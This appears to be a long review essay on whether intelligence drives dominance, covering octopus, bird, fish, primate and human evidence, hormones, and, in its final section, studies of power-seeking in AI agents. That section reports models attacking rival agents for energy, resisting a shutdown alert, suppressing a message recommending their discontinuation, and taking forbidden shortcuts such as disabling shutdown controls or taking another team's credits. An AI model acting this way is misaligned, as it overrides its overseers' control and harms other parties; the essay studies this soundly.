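The octopus also uses force, sometimes punching a fish with one arm and driving it to the edge of the group or away from the hunt. Octopuses attacked fish more than any other member of the group did, and no fish attacked an octopus. Their main targets were blacktip groupers, which mostly wait for others to find food. Punching was less common when blue goatfish, the best explorers, were present, and more common when the group covered little ground.

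Octopuses gain from keeping the right partners. When hunting alone, they spread their webs over coral or rock 7.6 times per 100 seconds, for about 5 seconds each time. With blue goatfish, they did so 2.4 times per 100 seconds, for about 14 seconds each time. In a field experiment, octopuses stayed longer over objects that contained food, so the longer stops with goatfish probably mean more successful hunting.

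Octopuses seem to punch fish to manage a hunt by force, and they could do this purely to get more food. However, in 2021 Sampaio and colleagues described some punches that brought no visible benefit, and suggested that these might be spite, or punishment that makes a fish behave better later. In either case, control over fish isn't rank among octopuses, and observing 13 hunts with fish doesn't show how an octopus would treat another octopus.

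### What happens in a tank

Octopuses that live alone in the sea can form hierarchies when people keep them together. *I Know My Neighbour* (Tricarico, Borrelli and colleagues, 2011) lists seven species in which researchers have reported this. High rank can bring benefits. If a group has one large den and several small ones, for example, the dominant octopus takes the large one.

Tricarico and colleagues also tested whether octopuses remember their opponents. They matched common octopuses by size into 24 pairs and kept the two members of each pair in neighbouring tanks for three days, separated by either a clear or an opaque wall. Each pair then spent 15 minutes together on each of three days. In the final test, half of the octopuses met the same opponent again and the other half met strangers.

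Octopuses that had met before waited longer than strangers before interacting, touched less and kept the same dominance relation. Among the 12 pairs of strangers, eight octopuses that had been dominant became subordinate, three stayed dominant, and one pair reached no clear result. Octopuses apparently remember at least whether they have met another octopus before. In captive cuttlefish, by contrast, hierarchies seem to depend on each animal's own record of wins and losses, as in Hemelrijk's model, and not on which opponent it faces.

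The hierarchies could be an artefact of captivity. In the sea, a beaten octopus can leave, much as female Asian elephants seem to avoid rivals by feeding elsewhere. In a tank, it keeps meeting the winner and may have to give way to avoid another fight. Tricarico and colleagues point out that some lizards, crustaceans, canaries and cats that normally live alone or defend territories also form hierarchies in confinement. Crowding affects aggression even when the animals' companions stay the same. Cuttlefish in a small tank displaced each other three times as often as those in a large one.

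Another possibility is that crowding brings out a capacity the animals already have. The pairs in the experiment settled into stable relations after very little time together, which would be surprising if they had no ability to deal with rivals. The events at Jervis Bay support this view, because those octopuses could have swum away. Wild algae octopuses also support it, because they form hierarchies based on size when they gather to mate.

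Evidence from a crowded population in the Bahamas is less clear. O'Brien, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental assessment of social tolerance and den ecology*, put 100 artificial dens in a saltwater lake with an unusually large number of Caribbean reef octopuses. Fifteen octopuses moved in, and no two shared a den. This is weak evidence of avoidance, because if 15 octopuses chose among 100 dens at random, there would be about a one in three chance of no sharing. Their preference for dens that stood alone over dens that touched another is better evidence. A population can apparently be dense without forming ranks if its members have room to keep their distance.

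Both accounts are probably partly right. Confinement makes the animals meet repeatedly, but not every octopus responds by competing.

### A more tolerant octopus

*Octopus laqueus*, a small species from the reefs of Okinawa, seems to tolerate others of its species well. For *Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus*, Edsinger, Pnini and colleagues (2020) kept more than 100 of them in shared tanks without lids, and very few escaped or disappeared. At night the octopuses touched each other without obvious aggression. In the morning, some shared a clay pot even when there was a pot for each of them.

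The octopuses still preferred some distance. When there were as many pots as octopuses, Edsinger and colleagues found animals sharing a pot on 19 of 31 days. If six octopuses chose among six pots at random, at least two would share on more than 98 per cent of days. In single-sex tanks, an average of 2.7 females shared a pot each day, but only 0.6 males. Random choice would produce three or more. There were only two tanks of each sex, so a few unfriendly males could explain part of the difference.

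When six octopuses shared two pots, usually five squeezed in and one stayed outside. The researchers checked the tanks once a day, so they couldn't tell whether the one outside had left by choice or lost a fight. Either way, the others put up with close company to get shelter, while a less tolerant species might have fought for sole possession.

Sharing occurs in the wild too. Humbert's *Conspecific Co-Denning in Octopus Bimaculoides* reports two-spot octopuses sharing dens near San Diego between March and August 2026, including pairs of the same sex, so mating can't explain every case. The two-spot octopus is also one of the seven species that form hierarchies in the laboratory, so it can be tolerant in one setting and competitive in another. Labelling it simply "solitary" or "hierarchical" in a comparison of species would be misleading.

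### No drive, or no occasion?

Cephalopods show the behaviour that makes up dominance. They take dens by force, guard mates and, if they keep meeting, settle who gives way to whom. Octopuses that live far apart have few chances to do this, which explains the shortage of hierarchies in the wild better than a lack of ability does. The tolerance shown by *Octopus laqueus* suggests that species may also differ in how readily they compete, though nobody has compared them under the same conditions.

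Like the knifefish and the solitary primates, octopuses compete for control without living in societies, which is further evidence against LeCun's explanation. Testosterone isn't a general explanation either, because molluscs appear to lack the receptor through which it acts in vertebrates. But cephalopods don't support the idea that intelligence brings a strong urge to outrank others. The evidence doesn't suggest that the cleverer species fight more, and most contests between cephalopods have an obvious prize.

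No one yet knows whether any cephalopod has a dominance drive. Researchers could test for one in octopuses by housing them without potential mates and giving them plenty of food, more identical dens than they need, and each a route away from its neighbours. If some still crossed the tank to evict others, competition for shelter, food or mates would be a poor explanation, and so would confinement. If none did, the octopuses at Jervis Bay were probably fighting over better dens or mates.

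## Tests within a single species

Researchers have also compared individuals of the same species to test whether better learners rank higher. In a few cases, they have changed an animal's brain or hormones to see whether it competes more.

### Rank and learning

High-ranking animals learn better in some species. Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus*, cite tests in which dominant starlings, mice and mountain chickadees outperformed subordinate ones. The pattern was reversed in crab-eating macaques. Monkeys that fell in rank when they moved to a different group made fewer errors in learning which object or colour to choose. But the macaque researchers repeatedly removed monkeys from their groups and returned them, so the top-ranked ones may have done badly because they constantly had to defend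 their position.

Rank can also affect learning. In one mouse experiment that Langley and colleagues describe, the mouse that became subordinate in each pair then did worse at spatial learning, and the more attacks a mouse had received, the worse it did. Testing the mice only after they had settled their ranks would have made it look as if the cleverer mouse had won.

Other studies found no link. Guadagno and Triki, in *Executive functions and brain morphology of male and female dominant and subordinate cichlid fish*, tested 43 fish of a species in which a large breeding pair dominates its smaller helpers. Dominant and subordinate fish did equally well at reversing a learned rule, swimming round a transparent barrier and remembering where an object had gone. However, the researchers classed the largest fish as dominant and the smallest as subordinate, so they were partly comparing older fish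 with younger ones. Latchem (2025) concluded that rank can influence some aspects of cognition but not general learning ability. According to *The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis in threat detection*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by Varholick, Bailoo and colleagues (2021) found little evidence of systematic differences between dominant and submissive male laboratory mice. It covered common behavioural measures rather than intelligence alone.

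Martina, Cowlishaw and Carter (2020), in *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task*, tested whether high-ranking wild baboons in Namibia would learn sooner than others which colour of food to avoid. They offered 38 baboons two piles of dyed corn, one of which was bitter. No baboon showed any sign of learning, probably because a drought had made them willing to eat bitter food, so the experiment can't show whether rank affects learning speed.

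Low-ranking animals may also know more than their test results suggest. In 1999 Christine Drea and Kim Wallen published an experiment on a colony of 55 rhesus macaques, which they had trained to separate on command into high-ranking and low-ranking families. The monkeys had to learn which colour went with food. The high-ranking families did well in every condition, but the low-ranking ones did well only when the high-ranking families were absent. Low-ranking monkeys that had already solved a problem while separated from the high-ranking families did badly on it once the whole colony was together. Aggression was rare during the tests, so Drea and Wallen thought the low-ranking monkeys were holding back voluntarily.

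Testing animals in their groups can make subordinates look less intelligent than they are. A low-ranking monkey that leaves food alone when a superior is watching may be using its intelligence to avoid trouble, which also complicates the idea that clever animals seek rank.

Brain scans have not settled the question. Noonan, Sallet and colleagues (2014), in *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques*, scanned 25 captive macaques and found that higher-ranking ones had more grey matter in the amygdala, the hypothalamus and part of the brainstem. Lower-ranking ones had more in parts of the striatum, which is involved in habits and rewards. Most of these differences reappeared when the researchers rescanned 15 of the monkeys a few months later. These regions lie below the cortex, and Lindenfors and colleagues also linked the amygdala to male competition across species. Rank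 therefore seems to be associated with brain systems for emotion and motivation, but the scans cannot show whether the differences came before or after the monkeys' ranks, and the study did not test learning.

### Testing pheasants before they have ranks

Two pheasant studies show how hard it is to separate cause from consequence. For *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task* (2018), Langley, van Horik and colleagues kept 18 wild-caught males in a pen with 16 females. They put 15 of the males, one at a time, into an arena with two tunnels, only one of which led out. Each bird had 14 tries.

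Higher-ranking males chose the right tunnel more often. After a wrong first choice, the estimated success rate was about 72 per cent for a male of average rank, 88 per cent for one a standard deviation higher in rank, and 48 per cent for one a standard deviation lower. High-ranking males were no quicker to leave the starting point, so they probably weren't just keener to get out. But we might expect better learners to improve faster from one trial to the next, and high-ranking males did not. The males also had their ranks before the test, so either cleverness or rank could have come first.

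The researchers then tried to test birds before they had ranks. They reared 194 chicks, and 149 of them took a test in which the upper of two covered wells always held a mealworm. The researchers released the birds into the surrounding countryside when the birds were ten weeks old. The following March they recaptured 11 of the males and worked out their ranks from fights in a large aviary.

Eight males had both a chick score and an adult rank. Accuracy as a chick had no correlation with adult rank. Chicks that needed fewer trials to learn tended to rank higher as adults, but the correlation was 0.52, and with eight birds it would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. This is close to the most convincing kind of test of individuals, but the sample is so small that it could have detected only a very strong link.

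The other half of the experiment tested whether pressure from rivals holds low-ranking males back. Each male shared an aviary with two or four females and no other males, and most males crowed more there than they did among rivals. If low rank hurt a male's learning only while stronger males were around, the differences in learning should have disappeared. But among the eight adults that completed the test, those that ranked high among other males still learned faster.

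Langley and colleagues suggest that the effects of past fights persist after the rivals have gone, but a difference in ability that existed before the fights would explain the result equally well. The two pheasant studies also agree only in part. In the tunnels, high-ranking males were more accurate but learned no faster. With the wells, they learned faster but were not clearly more accurate overall. Males living with four females also did better than males living with two, so a bird's score depends on the group it lives in as well as its ability.

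### Guppies bred for large and small brains

An experiment that changes intelligence avoids the question of which came first. The nearest thing to one began at Uppsala University, where Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues bred guppies for brain size. Guppies are small freshwater fish that reproduce quickly, but nobody can weigh the brain of a living guppy, so the researchers had to choose breeders after their deaths. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* explains the method:

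1. Set up 75 pairs and let them breed. Do this three times over, to get three separate populations.
2. Kill the parents, weigh their brains and calculate how much heavier or lighter each brain is than expected for the fish's body size.
3. Add the two parents' figures to give each pair a score.
4. Breed the offspring of the highest-scoring quarter with each other, and likewise those of the lowest-scoring quarter, but never pair siblings.
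5. Repeat with each new generation.

After two generations, relative brain size was 9.0 per cent greater in large-brained females than in small-brained females, and the gap among males was 7.7 per cent. In a sample of 36 males from the fourth generation, the gap was 13.8 per cent. Large-brained females also had more neurons than small-brained females.

The large-brained fish did better on some tests of learning. Large-brained females did better at a task involving numbers, and *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed whether the result for females showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. The maze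 result strengthens the case made by Kotrschal and his colleagues. However, brain size made no difference to how well guppies recognised familiar companions or learned to tell new ones apart, which are abilities a fish would need to keep track of its rivals.

In the preprint *Revisiting the social brain hypothesis*, van der Bijl, Buechel and colleagues (2018) used these fish to test how a larger brain affects contests. They staged contests between pairs of males and used the fishes' movements to estimate when one became dominant. Because a contest ends when the loser gives up, they predicted that its length would depend on the loser's brain size. Contests ended much sooner when the loser had a large brain, and the researchers concluded that large-brained males are better at judging when they are going to lose.

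Van der Bijl and his co-authors also reported that the winner's brain size had no effect, but their results leave this uncertain. In the supplement, they estimate that a large-brained winner shortened the contest by half as much as a large-brained loser did. That estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero (p = 0.28) or from the loser's effect, since the two effects differ by only about 0.8 standard errors if the estimates are roughly independent. The effect of the loser's brain size is more secure. It stayed significant in 36 of 45 re-analyses with different settings and never changed direction.

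The result fits the theory that better judgement makes serious fights rarer or shorter. But these figures measure how quickly the contests ended, not whether large-brained males won more of them. A male may also give up sooner because he cares less about winning.

Another experiment supports that second reading. In *Brain size affects responsiveness in mating behaviour to variation in predation pressure*, Corral-López, Romensky and colleagues (2020) watched guppies from the same breeding programme mate under different levels of danger from predators and at different sex ratios. Small-brained males courted more intensively and were more aggressive than large-brained ones. *The link between brain size, cognitive ability, mate choice and sexual behaviour*, a doctoral thesis that seems to describe the same experiment, also reports that large-brained males made fewer dominance displays to other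 males but mated no less often.

The large-brained males threatened their rivals less and apparently lost no matings as a result. If intelligence itself made animals seek dominance, they should have threatened their rivals more. Pawlowski, Lowen and Dunbar suggested that clever low-ranking primates behave in much the same way as these fish. This is the best direct evidence in animals for Zador and LeCun's view, although it comes from one species of fish and the breeding changed other traits besides intelligence.

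In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) described some of the other changes. They filmed single guppies for 15 minutes in an unfamiliar round tank and measured how much of the stress hormone cortisol other guppies produced after half an hour in a brightly lit beaker. The table combines their results with those of the other experiments.

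| Measure | Large-brained guppies, compared with small-brained ones |
|---|---|
| Calming down in a new tank | Faster |
| Exploring a new tank | More |
| Time spent in the exposed centre | More for females, no difference for males |
| Cortisol after confinement | Less |
| Eating an unfamiliar food | Less often |
| Aggression and courtship by males | Less |
| Giving up a contest they are about to lose | Sooner |

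Fear is a poor explanation for why the large-brained males gave up early, because they were calmer under stress and no less bold. We might have expected them to be more aggressive, since Kotrschal and colleagues call the large-brained fish more "proactive", a personality type that is associated with higher testosterone in other species. Guppies may also not be typical. In their meta-analysis, *Linking personality and cognition*, Dougherty and Guillette (2018) found that personality and learning are related across a range of species, but that the direction of the relationship varies widely.

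The breeding also changed the fishes' bodies. Large-brained males had longer tails and genitalia, according to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, and Kotrschal (2015) reports that their guts were 20 per cent smaller. A male with a longer tail may look different to rivals, and one with a smaller gut may have less energy to spend on fighting. Any of these changes could affect how a male competes, regardless of what he has learned.

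The number of fish also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fish from the same population share ancestors, so chance differences between the large-brained and small-brained lines can affect all of them. The study therefore has only three independent comparisons, one per population. If brain size had no effect on aggression, all three would still differ in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

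The gap of about 9 per cent in brain size between the large-brained and small-brained guppies is also small compared with the differences between species. The capuchin's relative brain size exceeds the gorilla's by about 19 per cent, and a human brain is about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Even the large-brained guppies cannot plan a coalition. The experiment is good evidence that slightly better learning does not necessarily make a fish more aggressive, but intelligence could have other effects once an animal can recruit allies or work out what high rank would bring.

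### What testosterone does

Testosterone might drive dominance seeking if intelligence does not, as the 2019 essay proposed. High-ranking animals often have more testosterone, but winning contests can raise it, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that testosterone drives the behavior.

The leading theory of this feedback is the challenge hypothesis, which John Wingfield and colleagues proposed in 1990 to explain hormone levels in birds. They argued that a male's testosterone rises above the level he needs for breeding when rivals challenge him, and stays low when he is caring for young. Testosterone should therefore correlate with aggression mainly when ranks or territories are in dispute, and less in a settled hierarchy. Tests of the theory have had mixed results. In a 2019 review, Wolfgang Goymann, Ignacio Moore and Rui Oliveira reported that males of most bird species tested show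 no rise in testosterone when a rival intrudes on their territory.

Experiments that change testosterone levels are more informative. In 1939, W. C. Allee, Nicholas Collias and Catharine Lutherman injected low-ranking hens with testosterone. The hens became more aggressive and rose in the pecking order, some to the top. Nothing suggests that they became more intelligent, so the result is close to what Zador and LeCun would predict. But testosterone also makes a hen's comb grow, and other hens may have yielded partly because of the larger comb.

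In a 1977 study, Alan Dixson and Joe Herbert gave testosterone to castrated male talapoin monkeys. The males' rank order did not change, but higher-ranking males became more aggressive toward those below them. The hormone seems to have made males more willing to attack opponents they could already beat. Rank in a monkey group also depends on allies and the group's memory of past fights, and giving a male testosterone changes neither.

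An animal can rise in rank while becoming less aggressive. In a study published in 1991, Michael Raleigh and colleagues removed the dominant male from groups of captive vervet monkeys and gave one of the remaining males a drug that increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The treated males became dominant while spending more time in friendly contact with females, whose support they gained. When the researchers gave a male a drug that reduces serotonin activity, his rival became dominant.

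Species in which females dominate are a harder test of the testosterone claim. Female ring-tailed lemurs dominate every male in their group, although males have more testosterone. Female spotted hyenas also dominate most males and have less testosterone than the males that join their clans. In 2019, Colin Vullioud and colleagues found that when two hyenas competed, the one that could count on more support from the clan usually won. Females mostly stay in their birth clan, while many males leave, so the females have more allies.

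Hormones still matter in some of these species. In meerkat groups, one female does most of the breeding, and she attacks and sometimes evicts the other females. In a study published in 2021, Drea and colleagues gave dominant females a drug that blocks testosterone and related hormones late in pregnancy. The treated mothers became less aggressive, and their pups were less aggressive too. So these hormones can promote dominance in females, partly through effects before birth that hormone levels in an adult's blood don't reliably indicate.

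In people the effects are small. Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined studies of testosterone and aggression in a 2020 meta-analysis:

| Comparison | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|
| Normal level of testosterone | 0.05 |
| Change in testosterone, for example during a competition | 0.11 |
| Dose of testosterone instead of a placebo | 0.05, not significant |

A correlation of 0.05 accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the differences between people. Most of these studies measured aggression with laboratory games or questionnaires, so they may miss effects on serious conflict, and aggression is not the same as wanting status.

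Gideon Nave and colleagues tested the desire for status more directly in 2018. They gave 243 men either testosterone gel or a placebo and asked them to choose between brands of similar quality. The men given testosterone had a stronger preference for the higher-status brands. They also liked a product more when it was described as raising their status, but not when it was described as giving them power. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, the researchers reported that testosterone made men more likely to give the tempting wrong answer to trick questions, though later experiments found weak and inconsistent effects on this test. The results suggest that testosterone can increase the desire for status without improving reasoning. But preferring high-status brands is very different from seeking dominance, and one dose may not have the same effect as years of exposure.

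### Intelligence and power in people

Humans are the only species for which researchers have both good intelligence tests and large samples. But most of the human studies are about leadership. A manager or a member of parliament holds power that others have granted, usually without force or threat, so these studies measure dominance only indirectly.

In 2004, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after correcting for imperfect measures and for the narrow range of intelligence in many groups. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would also score higher on leadership about 59 per cent of the time, which is a small advantage. Many of the studies relied on other people's opinions of who led well, and people may credit leaders with intelligence because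 they lead.

Sweden's military records avoid that problem. For decades nearly all Swedish men took an intelligence test at about 18, long before any of them ran a company or a town. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer matched the scores of more than a million men to later records of who became a chief executive. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, so about one man in six scored higher. When the researchers combined cognitive ability with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability, the median head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent.

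In 2017, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used the same kind of records and found that Swedish politicians also scored higher on intelligence and rated leadership ability than the people they represented. The politicians outscored their own brothers too, so a privileged family does not fully explain the difference. These studies cover men in one rich democracy, and different traits might matter where leaders take power by force.

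People who gain power are on average more intelligent than the rest, so Zador and LeCun's remark that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest is misleading if it means that power and intelligence are unrelated. The remark is otherwise consistent with this evidence. There are far more clever people than powerful positions, so most of the cleverest will never hold one even if intelligence helps. Being much more intelligent than the group may also be a disadvantage. A 2017 study of 379 middle managers by John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton found that colleagues' ratings of their leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

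Gaining power is different from wanting it. Intelligent people may get more leadership positions because they do well at school, solve problems that others want solved, or impress the people who appoint leaders. These advantages are leverage in the sense used for animals, and they would produce a correlation between intelligence and leadership even if everyone wanted power equally.

Studies of personality come closer to measuring the wish for power, and they show little connection with intelligence. In 2022, Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined 272 studies with more than 160,000 participants. Of the five broad personality traits, openness to experience (0.20) and neuroticism (−0.09) were the most strongly correlated with intelligence. The correlation with extraversion, which includes assertiveness, was weaker than either. This average could hide a small positive link with assertiveness,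 because sociability, another part of extraversion, went with slightly lower intelligence. Even so, there is no sign of a strong tendency for intelligent people to be more assertive.

In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples to test whether more intelligent people score higher on Machiavellianism (the readiness to manipulate others for personal gain), narcissism or psychopathy. They found no consistent link. So even if the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis correctly explains how primates became intelligent, more intelligent people today do not seem to be more manipulative. However, people do not always admit to manipulation on a questionnaire, and intelligent people may be better at hiding it.

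The wish to lead appears to matter at least as much as intelligence in determining who leads. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Judge and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.37 between leadership and a dominant personality, compared with 0.27 for intelligence in a later study. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff found one reason in 2009, when they had small groups of students solve mathematics problems together. Members with more dominant personalities gained more influence, and the others rated them as more competent, although they were no better at mathematics. They gained this reputation largely by speaking up first and more often. In 94 per cent of cases, the group's final answer was the first one anybody had proposed.

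## Power-seeking measured in artificial agents

Researchers can run experiments on software agents that would be impossible with animals. They can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail, and see whether it takes more control than before.

Models from one developer share data and training methods, much as related species share ancestors, so ten models from a few companies are not ten independent tests of whether power-seeking rises with capability. Developers also try to make each new model more capable and better behaved, so if newer models seek power less, the reason may be their safety training rather than their capability.

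### Agents that learn a pecking order

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple agents would form a hierarchy without being instructed to. The agents learned by reinforcement, trying out actions and gradually repeating those that earned a higher score. Six agents, each with its own small neural network, met in random pairs and chose to play hawk or dove. Each agent's only input was its opponent's identity. The table shows the score of the agent named on the left.

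| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Dove | −2 | 0 |

The agents received no reward for rank itself. They were all equally strong and had no programmed rule for when to attack. In DomWorld, by contrast, Hemelrijk programmed the agents to attack opponents they expected to beat.

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups. Pairs of agents settled into a pattern in which one usually played hawk and the other dove. The groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a circle, although about 98 per cent of random hierarchies among six agents would. Luck seems to have decided which agent ranked highest, because 300 groups should produce about 250 different hierarchies if every order were equally likely.

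High rank raised an agent's score even though the scoring rules did not reward rank itself. In a settled group with no circles of dominance, the top agent earns 5 points a round, the bottom agent loses 2, and each step up in rank adds 1.4 points. So these agents gained control because it raised their score, and nothing in the experiment suggests a dominance drive. A settled hierarchy also benefits the average agent, which gains 1.5 points a round. If agents could not tell opponents apart, they would be stable when each played hawk 38 per cent of the time, and the average agent would then lose about 0.8 points a round.

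Dominance relations weakened when the researchers scrambled the agents' information about whom they were facing, so recognising opponents was important. Because the researchers varied only this ability, the experiment cannot show whether cleverer agents form stricter hierarchies.

The agents resemble hens only loosely. Rachum and colleagues compared them with 14 flocks of four hens, and in both cases individuals tended to keep their rank. But they made the comparison by eye, and the methods differed considerably. They also compared groups of 12 agents with groups of 12 male mice, using the learning rate that made the agents most like the mice. Circles rarely included the top or bottom rank in either, but this would also happen if circles occurred at random. Among 12 animals, a circle of three neighbouring ranks can occur in ten positions, and only one of those includes the top rank, while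 three include the fifth.

Hierarchies could also persist when the researchers replaced four of a group's six trained agents with untrained ones. In a typical group, about 80 per cent of the newcomers' dominance relations with each other matched those of the agents they had replaced, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Rank can evidently depend on how a group treats whoever occupies a position, as it does for young macaques whose relatives support them.

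### Groups of language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they contain a good deal of information about bosses and subordinates. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested whether this information is enough to produce a ranking between models. Two models each rated how positive a film review was, saw the other's rating, and could then revise their own. The table shows how often each model moved toward the other's rating, in about 500 trials per row.

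| Pair | Labels | First model moved | Second model moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Two copies of one model | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Stronger first, weaker second | None | 76% | 75% |
| Stronger first, weaker second | Stronger senior | 37% | 78% |
| Stronger first, weaker second | Weaker senior | 77% | 74% |

Without labels, the stronger model gave way as often as the weaker one (third row), which casts doubt on Barkett's conclusion that differences in capability matter more than labels. A ranking appeared only when labels were added, but the labels also included a statement of whose judgement should take precedence, so a model could produce this result simply by following instructions. In a pilot that gave only credentials and expertise, the gap was a non-significant 6 percentage points. The study also measures influence more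 than dominance, because changing one's mind about a film review involves no force or threat.

Other experiments assign power from the start. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), for example, copies of a model share a resource, and the "king" may take any amount of what remains. This design can show how a model uses power it is given, but not whether it would seek power.

*TerraLingua* (2026) gives its agents no objective. They live for a limited time in a simulated world where they must find energy to survive, and they can talk, reproduce and leave written records for later agents. Cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at governance emerged. The attempts at governance could be bids for control or ways to solve shared problems. Because the agents are language models, they might also be imitating governments described in their training data.

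In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents side by side with little energy and no food. Each could share its energy or kill the other and take its energy. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models from Google did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared in 83 per cent of trials.

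Masumori and Ikegami associate the attacks with stronger models, but the evidence is poor. GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, never attacked, and the smaller Gemini model attacked as often as the larger one. In another experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure by crossing lethal poison, and the more capable models avoided the poison less often. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, while the smaller model in each family obeyed in 33 to 83 per cent of trials.

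Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model in each condition. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent when the researchers described the situation as a game. With six trials per condition, that would be a fall from five attacks to one, which is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

### Comparing more and less capable models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment that looked for a desire for power by asking language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome, then checked whether it preferred outcomes that would give an AI more power. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

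Models moderately favoured non-coercive power (leverage, in the terms used for animals), and this preference did not change with capability. More capable models disfavoured coercive power (dominance) more strongly, though a few highly capable models were exceptions. However, larger models were less willing to have their values changed, which could matter if their developers wanted to correct them.

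Stated preferences are weak evidence of behaviour, particularly when developers train models to give acceptable answers. Larger models may also be no more accurate when they report on themselves. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their own emotional states with measurements of their internal activity. Among models with 1 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the larger models' ratings were no better at reflecting the particular state being rated. Emotions differ from preferences about power, but this result is still a reason to prefer studies of what models do.

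The largest such study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models through 11 simulated situations more than 600,000 times. In one, a model sorted messages for a chief executive and could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of each situation. Six were strategic features, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and its users' goals, which should matter to an agent that breaks rules to achieve something. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

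They then divided the models into four groups by capability, based mainly on how long a task each could complete. Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the variation explained by the 12 features, and this share showed no clear trend with capability. But more capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict of goals. Much of that difference came from the newest Claude models, which often responded to a conflict by asking the user for clarification before sending an email. Doing so breaks an instruction to send the email, but it is hardly power-seeking.

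Two studies measured more directly whether models take control that they don't need or are forbidden to take. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them routine jobs, such as creating a user account. They counted a model as seeking power if it took more access or resources than the job needed, evaded oversight or resisted termination. Another model flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, and people agreed with it on 40, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks.

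Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, at 5.6 per cent, but it often seems to have misread its assignment, since it could see the list of later tasks and started on them before anyone asked. The other models ranged from 0 to 1.5 per cent. Among the five models whose completion rates Azarm and colleagues discuss, those that finished more tasks tended to seek power slightly more. This is only weak evidence of a trend, because the rates amount to about six, four, three, one and no cases out of 400 tasks each. The model with no cases, Grok 4 Fast, tended to give up early on hard tasks. A model that is weak or gives up early may look harmless because it never reaches the point where extra access would help.

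Resistance to being stopped rose most clearly with capability. Azarm and colleagues sent the models a security alert with the correct code and an instruction to abandon their work. The researchers scored resistance separately from power-seeking.

| Family | Larger model's resistance score | Smaller or faster model's resistance score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
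| Gemini 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.71, but the study included no smaller Claude model. Three model families are too few to rule out chance, as with the three populations of guppies. The models' explanations also suggest suspicion more than self-preservation. Opus 4.6 wrote that the alert was an attempt to trick it, because the alert had arrived as a message from a user. Real attackers send such messages, so a model could resist more because it has learned to be careful. Either motive would cause the same problem for a person trying to stop the model.

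*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Across all conditions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1 per cent). Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of trials and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Rates differed far more between developers than between the two Gemini models. Capability alone is unlikely to explain this behaviour, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are strong models.

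None of these studies shows that power-seeking generally rises with capability. However, they would not detect a rise that begins only in models more capable than those tested, and by late 2026 developers had released much more capable models.

### How much the setting matters

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also varied the conditions. The counts in this table follow from the rates they report, with 210 trials per row.

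| Condition | Trials in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but monitored | 6 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical and the situation existential | 3 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

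Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from about 2 to 18 per cent. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In one blocked task, a cloud service was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

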